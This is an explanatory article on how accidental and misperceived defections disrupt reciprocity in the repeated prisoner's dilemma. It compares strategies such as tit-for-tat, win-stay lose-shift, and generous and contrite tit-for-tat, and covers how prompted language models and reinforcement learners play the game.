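# Accidental and misperceived defections in repeated games played by language models and reinforcement learners

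## Reciprocity, two kinds of error and two kinds of agent

Direct reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection when the same two parties meet repeatedly. Game theorists and biologists have studied it for decades with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and researchers now use the same game to study language models and other AI systems. Reciprocity works smoothly when players make the moves they intend and their partners see those moves correctly. But a player who retaliates against every defection will also retaliate against an accidental one, and the partner may then retaliate in return.

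### The game and its payoffs

In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets the reward R (3 points). If both defect, each gets the punishment P (1 point). If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T (5 points) and the other player gets the sucker's payoff S (0 points). The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these values in his 1984 book on cooperation, and they have stayed common since.

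In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the partner does (5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects), so two players who both reason this way get 1 point each instead of 3. The payoffs also satisfy 2R > T + S, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

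Repetition can discourage defection because players can punish it in later rounds, but in theory this fails when they know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there. Their choices in the round before it then have no influence on what follows, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out this argument, called backward induction, and adds that real people play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.

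Suppose instead that after each round the game continues with probability w, so that it lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, cooperating throughout earns an expected 3/(1 − w). Defecting throughout earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation does at least as well when w ≥ 1/2. Against a milder partner, who only copies the last move, a player might defect once and then return to cooperating. This gains 2 points now but loses 3 in the next round, which happens with probability w, so it has no advantage when 3w ≥ 2, or w ≥ 2/3. With these payoffs, a game that lasts three rounds on average is therefore long enough to support cooperation, provided nobody makes mistakes.

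### Strategies as four probabilities

In a memory-one strategy, each move after the first depends only on the previous round. The strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first). CD, for instance, means that the player cooperated and the partner defected, which gave the player a score of 0. Every strategy in the table opens with cooperation.

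| Strategy | [CC, CD, DC, DD] | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | [1, 0, 1, 0] | Copy the partner's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | [1, g, 1, g] | Copy, but answer a defection with cooperation with probability g |
| Grim (memory-one version) | [1, 0, 0, 0] | Cooperate only after mutual cooperation |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | [1, 0, 0, 1] | Repeat the last move after scoring 5 or 3, change it after 1 or 0 |
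| Forgiver | [1, 0, 1, 1] | Defect only after scoring 0 |

Generous tit-for-tat, a variant of the strategy that won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, forgives a defection with probability g. If g is too high, other players can exploit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a formula by Per Molander, g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}. Both terms can be checked for a long game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A partner who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − g, so the defection is unprofitable only if g is at most 1/3. A partner who always defects averages 1 + 4g points per round, which exceeds the 3 points from mutual cooperation once g passes 1/2. The formula takes the lower limit, so g = 1/3. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, a 1997 report by Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund on error-correcting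 strategies, gives the same value. The encyclopedia's text gives 25 per cent, which does not follow from its formula.

Grim cooperates until a defection occurs and then defects for the rest of the game. The memory-one version behaves almost identically, except that it would start cooperating again if both players cooperated by accident in the same round. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, exploits a partner who never retaliates. After DC it has just scored 5, so it keeps defecting.

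*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) defined Forgiver for a game in which the players take turns. Forgiver punishes a defection once and then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime. The vector [1, 0, 1, 1] translates that rule into simultaneous play. Results from one format do not always hold in the other. Zagorsky and colleagues point out that win-stay, lose-shift corrects errors when both players move at once but not when they alternate.

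Leniency and forgiveness are separate properties of a strategy. Leniency means waiting for more than one defection before punishing. Tit-for-two-tats is lenient because it retaliates only after two defections in a row, which requires two rounds of memory. Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after punishing a partner or after suffering a defection. The strategy Forgiver is forgiving but not lenient, because it retaliates after the first defection.

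### Slips, misreadings and intended defections

Suppose Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat and have cooperated for four rounds. In round five, Alice means to cooperate but defects by accident. Both players see and record the defection. This is an execution error, which game theorists also call a tremble or a trembling hand. Bob copies what he saw and defects in round six.

Now change the story so that Alice cooperates in round five exactly as she meant to, and Bob records a defection. This is a misperception. Alice's history shows five rounds of mutual cooperation while Bob's shows four and a betrayal. Bob defects in round six as before, but this time Alice has no idea why. (Bob must also be unable to read her move off his own score. One model that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes arranges this by adding random noise to the payoffs, from which the players have to infer each other's moves.)

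In a deliberate defection, Alice chooses D and plays D. The public record is the same as after the execution error, so Bob cannot tell the two apart from round five alone. He would need to know how often execution errors occur and how Alice has behaved in other rounds. Execution errors and misperceptions also need different repairs. Boerlijst and colleagues studied a variant of tit-for-tat that recovers well from execution errors but still falls into a feud after one misperception.

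Modellers usually fix an error rate ε, the probability per player and round that a move flips or that the partner misreads it. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, flip each player's intended move independently. Both players then move as intended with probability (1 − ε)², a given player slips alone with probability ε(1 − ε), and both slip with probability ε². At ε = 0.05, both move as intended in 90.25 per cent of rounds, each player slips alone in 4.75 per cent, and both slip in 0.25 per cent. Flips can also turn an intended defection into cooperation, so a player who means to defect will sometimes cooperate by mistake. *Its the thought that counts*, an experiment with human players, used a much higher error rate of 1/8 and a continuation probability of 7/8. Its games lasted eight rounds on average, so a player could expect about one wrong move per game.

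### How a prompted language model picks a move

A prompted agent is a language model that chooses its moves from written instructions and a written history, without training on the game. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) turned the payoffs into a few sentences of rules and labelled the options F and J, so that a word like "cooperate" would not steer the model. Each prompt contained the rules, the history so far and a question asking for the next choice. The model answered with a single token (a word or a piece of one). The experimenters set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The other player got its own prompt for the same round. The experimenters then added both moves and both scores to the history and repeated the process, for ten rounds in total.

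The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout, so the model learns about its partner only from its input text.

Prompts differ in ways that matter for forgiveness. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. His sample prompt gives the payoffs as 5, 3, 1 and 0, announces ten rounds and lists the moves so far. Nothing in it suggests that a move might go wrong. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt can instead include the probability that the game will end, and the agents write out a reason for each move.

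Such an agent has no written four-number strategy, but an experimenter can estimate one by counting its moves. Affonso counts how often a model cooperates after its partner cooperated, which he calls reciprocation, and how often it cooperates after its partner defected, which he calls forgiveness. The forgiveness rate combines two situations, CD and DD, so a model that ignores a first defection can score the same as one that retaliates once and then cooperates again, although only the first is lenient.

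A language model's initial tendencies in the game come from its earlier training on other material, and they vary widely between models. Cooperation rates in Affonso's study ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, so it is hard to generalise about language models as a group.

### How a reinforcement learner comes by its strategy

A reinforcement learner starts without a real strategy. It tries moves, receives the payoffs as rewards and shifts towards the moves that earned more. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a very simple learner that keeps one probability of cooperating and adjusts it in steps of 1/n according to how well the last round went. With n = 1, a single step switches the player fully between cooperating and defecting, which produces win-stay, lose-shift.

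Q-learning, a standard method, keeps more information. For each situation s (say, the four possible outcomes of the last round) and each move a, the learner stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total payoff still to come. Most of the time it plays the move with the higher estimate, and now and then it plays a random one to find out what happens. After receiving payoff r and arriving in a new situation s′, it corrects the estimate for the move it made:

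Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ shrinks later payoffs and plays the same mathematical role as the continuation probability w.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after mutual cooperation a learner's estimated value is 26 for defecting and 25 for cooperating. It defects, scores 5 and lands in situation DC, where the highest estimated value is 20. With γ = 0.9, the defection was worth 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23, so with α = 0.1 the estimate for defecting drops from 26 to 25.7. Three more defections with the same result bring it below 25, and cooperating then has the higher estimate.

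Once the estimates settle, the learner's preferred move in each of the four situations gives a memory-one strategy in which every probability of cooperating is one or zero. An experimenter can then see whether the learner has arrived at tit-for-tat, grim or an unnamed strategy. Larger systems replace the table of estimates with a neural network and may remember more than one round, which makes their strategies harder to identify.

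### Expecting errors

In ordinary training, the learner's chosen move is the one played. To train with errors, the program running the game flips each chosen move with probability ε before calculating the payoffs. For misperceptions, it leaves the move unchanged but alters the record the partner receives.

Errors during training change which situations a learner gets to practise. Two learners that have settled into cooperation without errors meet CC in every round, and their estimates for CD, DC and DD stop changing. If an accident happens later, their response depends on estimates left over from early training. When each player's error rate is ε = 0.05, 10,000 rounds in which both players mean to cooperate will include about 475 in which only the first player defects and another 475 in which only the second does. Exploratory defections look the same to the partner as accidental ones, so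 a learner whose partner never stops exploring gets some of this practice even without errors.

Practice with accidents may not make an agent forgiving. In *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, Ioannou (2013) adapted strategies with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new strategies from high-scoring ones, and included both execution errors and misperceptions. As errors became more likely, the strategies that prevailed tended to be less tolerant of defections. A genetic algorithm is not reinforcement learning, but it also adjusts strategies according to their payoffs.

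A prompted agent gets no such practice, but its prompt can include a warning that mistakes happen. In tests by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection. When they added to the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in round three.

Both language models and reinforcement learners can enter the game expecting errors or not expecting them. The usual comparison is between a prompted model that was not warned about errors and a learner that trained with them, so the two differ in what they expect as well as in the kind of agent they are. A fairer comparison would test each kind of agent with and without the expectation of errors, and measure whether it returns to cooperation after an accident and how many points are lost. These include the points both players lose before cooperation resumes and the points a forgiving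 agent loses to a partner who defects on purpose. If warned models recover and learners trained without errors do not, expectation explains more than the kind of agent does.

The prompts used by Akata and colleagues and by Affonso describe ten-round games. By backward induction, players should defect in such games whether or not anyone has made a mistake, so a model's refusal to forgive is weak evidence about how it handles accidents.

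## How one accidental defection spreads

Alice and Bob have cooperated for four rounds when Alice defects by accident in round five. Both see the defection, so their histories still match, and what happens next depends on the strategy they share. The table shows a few rounds of self-play with no further errors, with Alice's move listed first.

| Both players use | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
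|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| Grim | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC |
| Forgiver | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD |

With tit-for-tat, Bob retaliates in round six while Alice copies his earlier cooperation. In round seven they swap roles, and they keep taking turns defecting, each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another error ends this. If the player who is about to retaliate cooperates by accident, both return to cooperation. But if the player who is about to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting until one of them cooperates by accident, and then they go back to taking turns.

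Grim never returns to cooperation after a defection. The memory-one version returns only when both players cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens once in 10,000 rounds on average at an error rate of 1 per cent.

Win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Alice has just scored 5, so she defects again. Bob has scored 0, so he switches to defecting. Both then score 1, so both switch, and they cooperate again in round seven. Over rounds five and six, Alice scores 5 + 1 = 6, the same as she would have scored from two rounds of mutual cooperation, while Bob scores only 1. With these payoffs, a player who deliberately defects against win-stay, lose-shift loses nothing, and gains slightly on average if the game might end before the round of mutual defection.

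Forgiver produces the same trace as tit-for-tat, even though it is supposed to punish once and move on. Bob defects in round six and cooperates in round seven. But Alice was cooperating in round six, so his punishment counts as exploitation under her copy of the rule, and she punishes him for it. If either player slips during the resulting alternation, both make the same move in that round. Forgiver then cooperates after either CC or DD, whereas tit-for-tat cooperates only after CC.

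Generous tit-for-tat ends the cycle of retaliation by chance. Each time a player is about to retaliate, he cooperates instead with probability g, so the expected number of retaliations is (1 − g)/g, which is 2 when g = 1/3. The pair loses one point with each retaliation, because the two players together earn 5 points from a round of CD or DC and 6 from mutual cooperation. Including the point lost in round five, the pair loses 3 points on average. A win-stay, lose-shift pair loses 5 points, one in round five and four in the round of mutual defection, but it always returns to cooperation in round seven. The generous pair takes longer than that in four cases out of nine.

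### Tit-for-tat over a long game

Errors recur in a long game, and some occur while the players are still responding to the last one. A Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state, can account for this. The states are the four possible outcomes of a round. The strategies determine the players' intended moves after each outcome, and each intended move then flips with probability ε.

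After CC, two tit-for-tat players both intend to cooperate. After CD, Alice intends to defect and Bob to cooperate, so the intended outcome is DC. After DC it is CD, and after DD it is DD. Adding the errors gives these probabilities for the next round:

| From | To CC | To CD | To DC | To DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| CD | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
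| DC | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DD | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

Each row adds up to 1. For tit-for-tat each column does too, because it contains the same four numbers as each row in a different order. Suppose each outcome has a probability of one quarter in some round. The probability of CC in the next round is then a quarter of the first column's total, which is again one quarter. The same holds for the other three outcomes, so the probabilities stay equal. When ε lies strictly between 0 and 1, every entry in the table is positive, so the chain approaches these equal probabilities from any starting point.

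In the long run, each player cooperates half the time and scores (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose their moves by coin toss. This average doesn't depend on the error rate, so one slip in ten thousand moves eventually lowers scores as much as one slip in ten. Molander (1985) also found, in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, that tit-for-tat's performance falls drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels.

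The error rate ε still determines how quickly cooperation declines. If play starts with cooperation, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in round t with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ/2. At ε = 0.01, this probability is 91 per cent in round ten, and cooperation averages 95 per cent over the first ten rounds but 62 per cent over 200. Molander's result therefore concerns long games, and would barely be visible in an experiment with ten-round games and a 1 per cent error rate. At ε = 0.1, the ten-round average is 68 per cent.

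### What each strategy earns against itself

The same method works for every memory-one strategy. The figures below are long-run averages per round, calculated by solving the chain for each strategy with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, not measured in an experiment or tournament. In the last column, each strategy plays against a partner who always means to defect, instead of a copy of itself, and this partner also slips in 10 per cent of rounds.

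| Strategy | Cooperation in self-play, ε = 0.01 | Self-play payoff, ε = 0.01 | Self-play payoff, ε = 0.1 | Payoff against always defect, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 99.0% | 2.99 | 2.89 | 0.41 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 97.1% | 2.97 | 2.74 | 0.94 |
| Forgiver | 74.5% | 2.74 | 2.65 | 0.82 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 97.1% | 2.95 | 2.60 | 0.85 |
| Tit-for-tat | 50.0% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.20 |
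| Grim (memory-one version) | 1.5% | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| Always defect | 1.0% | 1.03 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift swap ranks between the two error rates. For Forgiver, an error is as likely to start an alternation as to end one, so at any positive error rate the players spend half their rounds alternating. Their average payoff is 2.75 − ε, which changes little with the error rate. Win-stay, lose-shift does very well when errors are rare, but each recovery passes through mutual defection, which earns each player only 1 point, so frequent errors lower its payoff. The two strategies' payoffs cross just below ε = 0.08. At ε = 0.1, Forgiver cooperates on 70 per cent of moves and win-stay, lose-shift on 76 per cent, but Forgiver still earns more because players who take turns being exploited earn more on average than players who both defect.

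The two least forgiving strategies earn more at the higher error rate. Their players defect nearly all the time, so most of their errors are accidental cooperation.

Always cooperate scores highest in self-play because an accidental defection never starts a feud. Its partner there never takes advantage of its forgiveness, but a committed defector does. Against a committed defector, always cooperate gets 0.41 points a round and tit-for-tat gets 1.20, as the last column shows. The more forgiving strategies in the table all score lower than tit-for-tat against that partner, so any amount of forgiveness has to be judged by results both in self-play and against a defector.

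### How much generosity is safe

Molander proposed adding some unconditional generosity to tit-for-tat and argued that a player can do this without risking exploitation. With the usual payoffs, his formula caps g, the probability of cooperating after a defection, at 1/3. Above 1/3, a partner gains by defecting once and then returning to cooperation, and above 1/2, even permanent defection gives a higher payoff than cooperating.

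When g, the generous player's chance of cooperating after a defection, is just above 1/3, the partner's best plan is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. The generous player always cooperates after the partner cooperates, so each defection earns the partner 5 points, and each cooperative round earns 3g on average. At g = 0.4, the partner averages (5 + 1.2)/2 = 3.1 points a round, slightly more than the 3 from steady cooperation, while the generous player averages 2.1. Above g = 0.6, the partner earns more by always defecting. At g = 0.7, a permanent defector averages 3.8 points a round and the generous player 0.3.

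These limits ignore the errors that made generosity necessary in the first place. Errors weaken punishment. Some retaliations fail to come off, and some of the partner's cooperative moves meet with an accidental defection anyway, so there is less difference between how the partner fares after cooperating and after defecting. Working out the limit for a single defection again, with errors on both sides, gives, for the usual payoffs,

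g ≤ 1 − (2 − ε)/[(1 − 2ε)(3 + ε)].

This equals 1/3 when ε is zero. It falls to 0.325 at an error rate of 1 per cent, 0.29 at 5 per cent and 0.23 at 10 per cent, so less generosity is safe when errors are frequent, even though generosity is more useful then. At a 10 per cent error rate, a partner can slightly exploit a generous player who keeps to g = 1/3. A partner who tries to defect after each round of cooperating, and to cooperate after each round of defecting, averages 2.82 points, against 2.72 for one who always tries to cooperate. Lowering g to 0.23 removes this incentive to defect but reduces the self-play payoff from 2.74 to 2.67.

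### Accepting punishment for one's own mistake

A generous strategy treats all defections alike, including those it shouldn't forgive. Contrite tit-for-tat distinguishes between them by tracking which player is in the wrong. Both players start in good standing. A player loses it by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. A defection counts as provoked only if the player is in good standing and the partner is not. The strategy is to cooperate unless provoked in this sense.

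When Alice defects by accident in round five, she loses her good standing. Bob, who is still in good standing, defects in round six. Alice cooperates in that round and scores 0, but she does not retaliate afterwards because Bob was entitled to retaliate against her. Her cooperation restores her standing, and both players cooperate in round seven. The sequence is DC, CD, CC, and each player scores 5 points over the two disturbed rounds, one fewer than they would have scored without the accident.

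Bob defects in round six after just being exploited, but Alice cooperates in round seven after the same thing happens to her. A memory-one strategy, which is a list of four probabilities, can't describe this behaviour because it has to treat the two situations identically. Treating them identically is how two Forgivers end up punishing each other's punishments.

Tracking standing helps a good deal. Contrite tit-for-tat has a self-play payoff of 2.98 at ε = 0.01 and 2.81 at ε = 0.1, calculated by solving a chain over the players' standings instead of their last moves. Both payoffs are higher than generous tit-for-tat's. Against always defect at ε = 0.1, it earns 1.19, almost as much as ordinary tit-for-tat. A player who defects on purpose also gains no more against it than against tit-for-tat, because they must then either accept one round of punishment or prolong the dispute. However, the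 strategy requires both players to agree on who defected first, and a misperceived move destroys that agreement.

### When the other players use different strategies

Self-play shows how a strategy copes with its own mistakes, but not whether it would spread through a population or score well against other strategies. To study how strategies spread, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated evolution among strategies that respond only to the partner's last move in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992). Tit-for-tat helped establish cooperation among defectors, then gave way to generous tit-for-tat.

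Win-stay, lose-shift could not take part in that simulation because it also depends on the player's own last move. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund ran longer simulations with a wider range of probabilistic strategies, subject to mutation and selection, and reported that win-stay, lose-shift was unexpectedly successful. It probably succeeded both because it recovers quickly from errors and because it limits the number of players who always cooperate. Among generous tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do almost as well as everyone else (2.72 points against 2.74 at ε = 0.1), so they can multiply until defectors arrive and exploit them. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps their numbers down because it goes on exploiting them after an accidental defection.

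Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift using tournaments, theoretical analysis and an ecological simulation, in which higher-scoring strategies become more common. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat did better when they had. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. The 1993 study used a different population, so the two results do not contradict each other as much as they seem to. Against a persistent defector, win-stay, lose-shift keeps switching back to cooperation and earns 0.85 in the payoff table, compared with 1.20 for tit-for-tat.

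Axelrod's tournaments had no accidental moves. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, got the surviving 1980 Fortran programs running again and had the 63 strategies play under the original match lengths. Tit-for-tat won again. When they reran the tournament with each move flipping with probability 0.01, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit-for-tat dropped from first to 28th. The new winner was a strategy that had originally finished 47th.

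A program by Otto Borufsen came third in 1980 and stayed in the top ten when noise was added. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but has special routines for escaping mutual defection and alternating defections, the two traps in the Markov chain above. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the other entrants, many of whom would probably have built in some error correction if the rules had mentioned errors.

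Noise is only part of tit-for-tat's problem. In Knight and colleagues' larger tournament of 272 strategies, it came 57th without errors, 70th at a 1 per cent error rate and 69th at 5 per cent. It lost far more places because of the more varied opponents than because of errors. Generosity can also help when there are no errors. When they added the entries from a 2012 tournament to Axelrod's field, without noise, generous tit-for-tat with g = 0.33 came third with 2.819 points a round, and tit-for-tat came fourth with 2.812.

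A single tournament can still favour strategies that happen to suit its entrants. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, addressed this by running thousands of tournaments. For each tournament, they randomly drew between 3 and 195 strategies from a software library, a match length of up to 200 rounds and an error rate. Every strategy played every other one, but not itself. Their main results for noisy games come from about 1,150 tournaments with error rates of at most 10 per cent. They ranked each strategy by its median finishing position, scaled so that 0 means first and 1 means last.

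The Derived Belief Strategy, designed for noisy games, ranked first with a median of 0. That median shows only that it won at least half of the tournaments it entered, although the paper concludes that it won them all. Two programs trained for noisy play followed, with medians of 0.008 and 0.013. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had also found trained strategies among the best in noisy tournaments. Fourth and fifth place went to two programs that use the match length to defect in the last two rounds. Omega tit-for-tat, built to break out of alternating retaliation, finished eleventh at 0.059. Ordinary tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift all missed the top fifteen.

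Some of the high-ranking strategies are surprisingly harsh. Spiteful tit-for-tat, in eighth place, copies its partner until the partner defects twice in a row, then defects for good. Fool Me Once, in twelfth, overlooks one defection but never forgives a second. Both are lenient toward a first defection, but neither can recover from repeated ones. In a long noisy game against a copy of itself, either would end up much like grim. In these tournaments, however, neither played a copy of itself, and many of their opponents were worth giving up on.

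Glynatsi and colleagues advise players to be generous when there is noise, but in their noisy tournaments, strategies that cooperated more often after being exploited tended to finish lower (a correlation of 0.34 with rank, where a higher rank number is worse), as did those that cooperated more often after mutual defection (0.55). The evidence for generosity comes mainly from the winners. After being exploited, winners of noisy tournaments tended to cooperate about half the time, whereas a sizeable group of winners in games without errors never did. In a regression that accounts for other features, the penalty for forgiveness after exploitation is also much smaller with noise (a coefficient of 0.06) than without it (0.30). These results suggest that errors reduce the penalty for forgiveness but don't make the most forgiving strategies the best ones.

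Rankings like these depend heavily on the range of error rates. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, ranked strategies over error rates from 0 to 1. Tit-for-two-tats came third, but this is not strong support for leniency, because the leading strategies owed their positions to tournaments in which more than half of all moves flipped, so that players mostly did the opposite of what they intended. When Glynatsi and Knight kept only error rates below one half, tit-for-two-tats dropped out of the top fifteen and Grudger, the library's name for grim, came fourth. (Forgiver, which came sixth, is not the [1, 0, 1, 1] rule of the same name.) That range still includes games in which 30 or 40 per cent of moves go wrong. At such rates a partner's behaviour depends so little on one's own that there is hardly any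 cooperation to restore, and defecting is close to the best that anyone can do.

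## Misperceived moves and conflicting histories

After a misperception, unlike after an execution error, the players can disagree about who defected first. If Bob misreads Alice's cooperation in round five as defection and defects in round six, he believes he is retaliating while Alice believes he defected first, and neither knows that their histories differ.

### One misread move in two records

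The table shows what each player remembers of rounds five to nine when both use the same strategy and make no further errors. Alice's move comes first in both columns. The two records differ only in round five.

| Both players use | Alice's record | Bob's record |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC, CD, DC, CD, DC | DC, CD, DC, CD, DC |
| Grim | CC, CD, DD, DD, DD | DC, CD, DD, DD, DD |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC, CD, DD, CC, CC | DC, CD, DD, CC, CC |
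| Contrite tit-for-tat | CC, CD, DC, CD, DC | DC, CD, DC, CD, DC |

Under tit-for-tat, Bob copies a defection that Alice never made, Alice copies his real one, and they take turns defecting from then on. Under grim, Bob defects in every round from round six on, and Alice does the same from round seven.

Win-stay, lose-shift gets the pair back to cooperation in round eight. Bob thinks he scored 0 in round five, so he switches to defecting. His defection then leads to one round of mutual defection and back to cooperation, just as an accidental one would. Bob's error costs him nothing, and Alice, who did nothing wrong, pays for all of it. (This assumes that Bob can't see his true score for round five.)

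The players recover without settling who defected first, because win-stay, lose-shift looks back only one round and both have the same record of round six. For any memory-one strategy that defects after CD, a misreading during mutual cooperation has the same effect as an accidental defection by the misreader one round later. A pair that recovers from the accidental defection will therefore recover from the misreading.

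### Why contrition fails

Contrite tit-for-tat uses more of the history than that, because a player's standing depends on earlier standings. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund noted in *The logic of contrition* (1997) that the strategy is vulnerable to misperceptions, and following the standings through the dispute shows why.

| Round | Moves | In bad standing, according to Alice | In bad standing, according to Bob |
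|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | CC | Nobody | Alice |
| 6 | CD | Bob | Nobody |
| 7 | DC | Nobody | Alice |
| 8 | CD | Bob | Nobody |

After an execution error, Alice accepts one round of punishment because she knows she has lost her good standing. The strategy works only if she also accepts punishment after a misreading, but in that case she believes she has done nothing wrong. She treats Bob's retaliation as an unprovoked defection and retaliates. Bob thinks they were even after round six, so he treats her retaliation as a second offence.

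If misreadings are the only errors in a game, contrite tit-for-tat plays exactly like tit-for-tat. A contrite player defects only when they believe they were provoked, so they always consider themselves in good standing. Every defection they see therefore looks unjustified, and they answer each one with a defection and never use the contrite part of the strategy.

Boerlijst and colleagues also simulated the evolution of 100 populations that started with players who always defect. They raised the temptation payoff to 5.5 and included a small rate of execution errors but no misperceptions. Seventy-nine of the populations ended up with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it. The researchers conclude that contrite tit-for-tat can't persist once misperceptions occur too.

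Their own proposal, Remorse, cooperates only if it is in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the previous round. It recovers from a slip, but one misreading sends a pair of Remorse players into a four-round cycle in which each averages 1.75 points, less than in tit-for-tat's alternation.

### Which strategies survive repeated misreadings

The next figures use the usual payoffs and the same method as the earlier figures for execution errors. Here, each player carries out every move as intended but misreads the partner's last move with probability ε.

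| Strategy | Self-play payoff, ε = 0.01 | Self-play payoff, ε = 0.1 | Payoff against always defect, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 2.98 | 2.84 | 0.60 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Forgiver | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.47 |
| Tit-for-tat, contrite or ordinary | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| Grim (memory-one version) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

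When moves are misperceived, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift each earn the same in self-play as they do with execution errors. Misreading the partner's last move always changes each strategy's next move, so it has the same effect as an execution error on that next move. Generous tit-for-tat does better than it does with execution errors, because it still cooperates a third of the time after misreading cooperation as defection. Grim does slightly worse because it ignores the partner's move after its own defection, so no misreading can bring it back to cooperation. With execution errors, cooperation can resume if both players accidentally cooperate in the same round.

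Boerlijst and colleagues describe a variant of win-stay, lose-shift, Prudent Pavlov, that returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. A pair using it loses 9 points in total after a single misreading, instead of 5. But a player who deliberately defects against it now loses points, getting 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three rounds instead of 9. Allowing for the chance that the game ends first, Prudent Pavlov deters such defections when the continuation probability is above about 0.62. It also cooperates with a permanent defector only every third round, while win-stay, lose-shift does so every second round. It recovers from both kinds of error without tracking the partner's standing.

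### Judging a partner by rewards

An agent that never looks at its partner's moves can't misread them. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, built reinforcement-learning agents that go by their own rewards instead. The agent compares its average reward so far with a threshold. Above the threshold it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The threshold is

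(1 − α) × (average reward when both cooperate) + α × (average reward when only the agent cooperates),

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is.

In the prisoner's dilemma those two averages are 3 and 0, so α = 0.1 puts the threshold at 2.7. Suppose Alice and Bob both follow the rule and Alice defects by accident in round five. Bob now has 12 points from five rounds, an average of 2.4, so he defects in round six. Alice's average is 3.4, so she keeps cooperating. Each of them then has 17 points from six rounds, an average of 2.83, and they both cooperate in round seven. Contrite tit-for-tat produces the same sequence after a slip, but here neither player has kept track of blame. If the slip had come after more than nine rounds of cooperation, Bob's average would have stayed above 2.7 and he wouldn't have retaliated. However, this tolerance also lets a partner defect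 on purpose in nearly one round in ten without punishment.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in the long run, the agent cooperates with a partner that always cooperates, and that a partner that keeps the agent's average below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The first guarantee doesn't extend to two agents that both use the rule. If both of their averages fall below 2.7 in the prisoner's dilemma, both defect, each earns 1 point a round, and neither average can return to 2.7.

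In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an agent can already infer from a score of 0 or 1 that its partner defected. The rule is more useful when the agent can infer little from a single reward. The main test was Fishery, a game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on each side and swim across, maturing on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so a cooperative agent leaves the young fish for its partner, and a selfish one catches everything.

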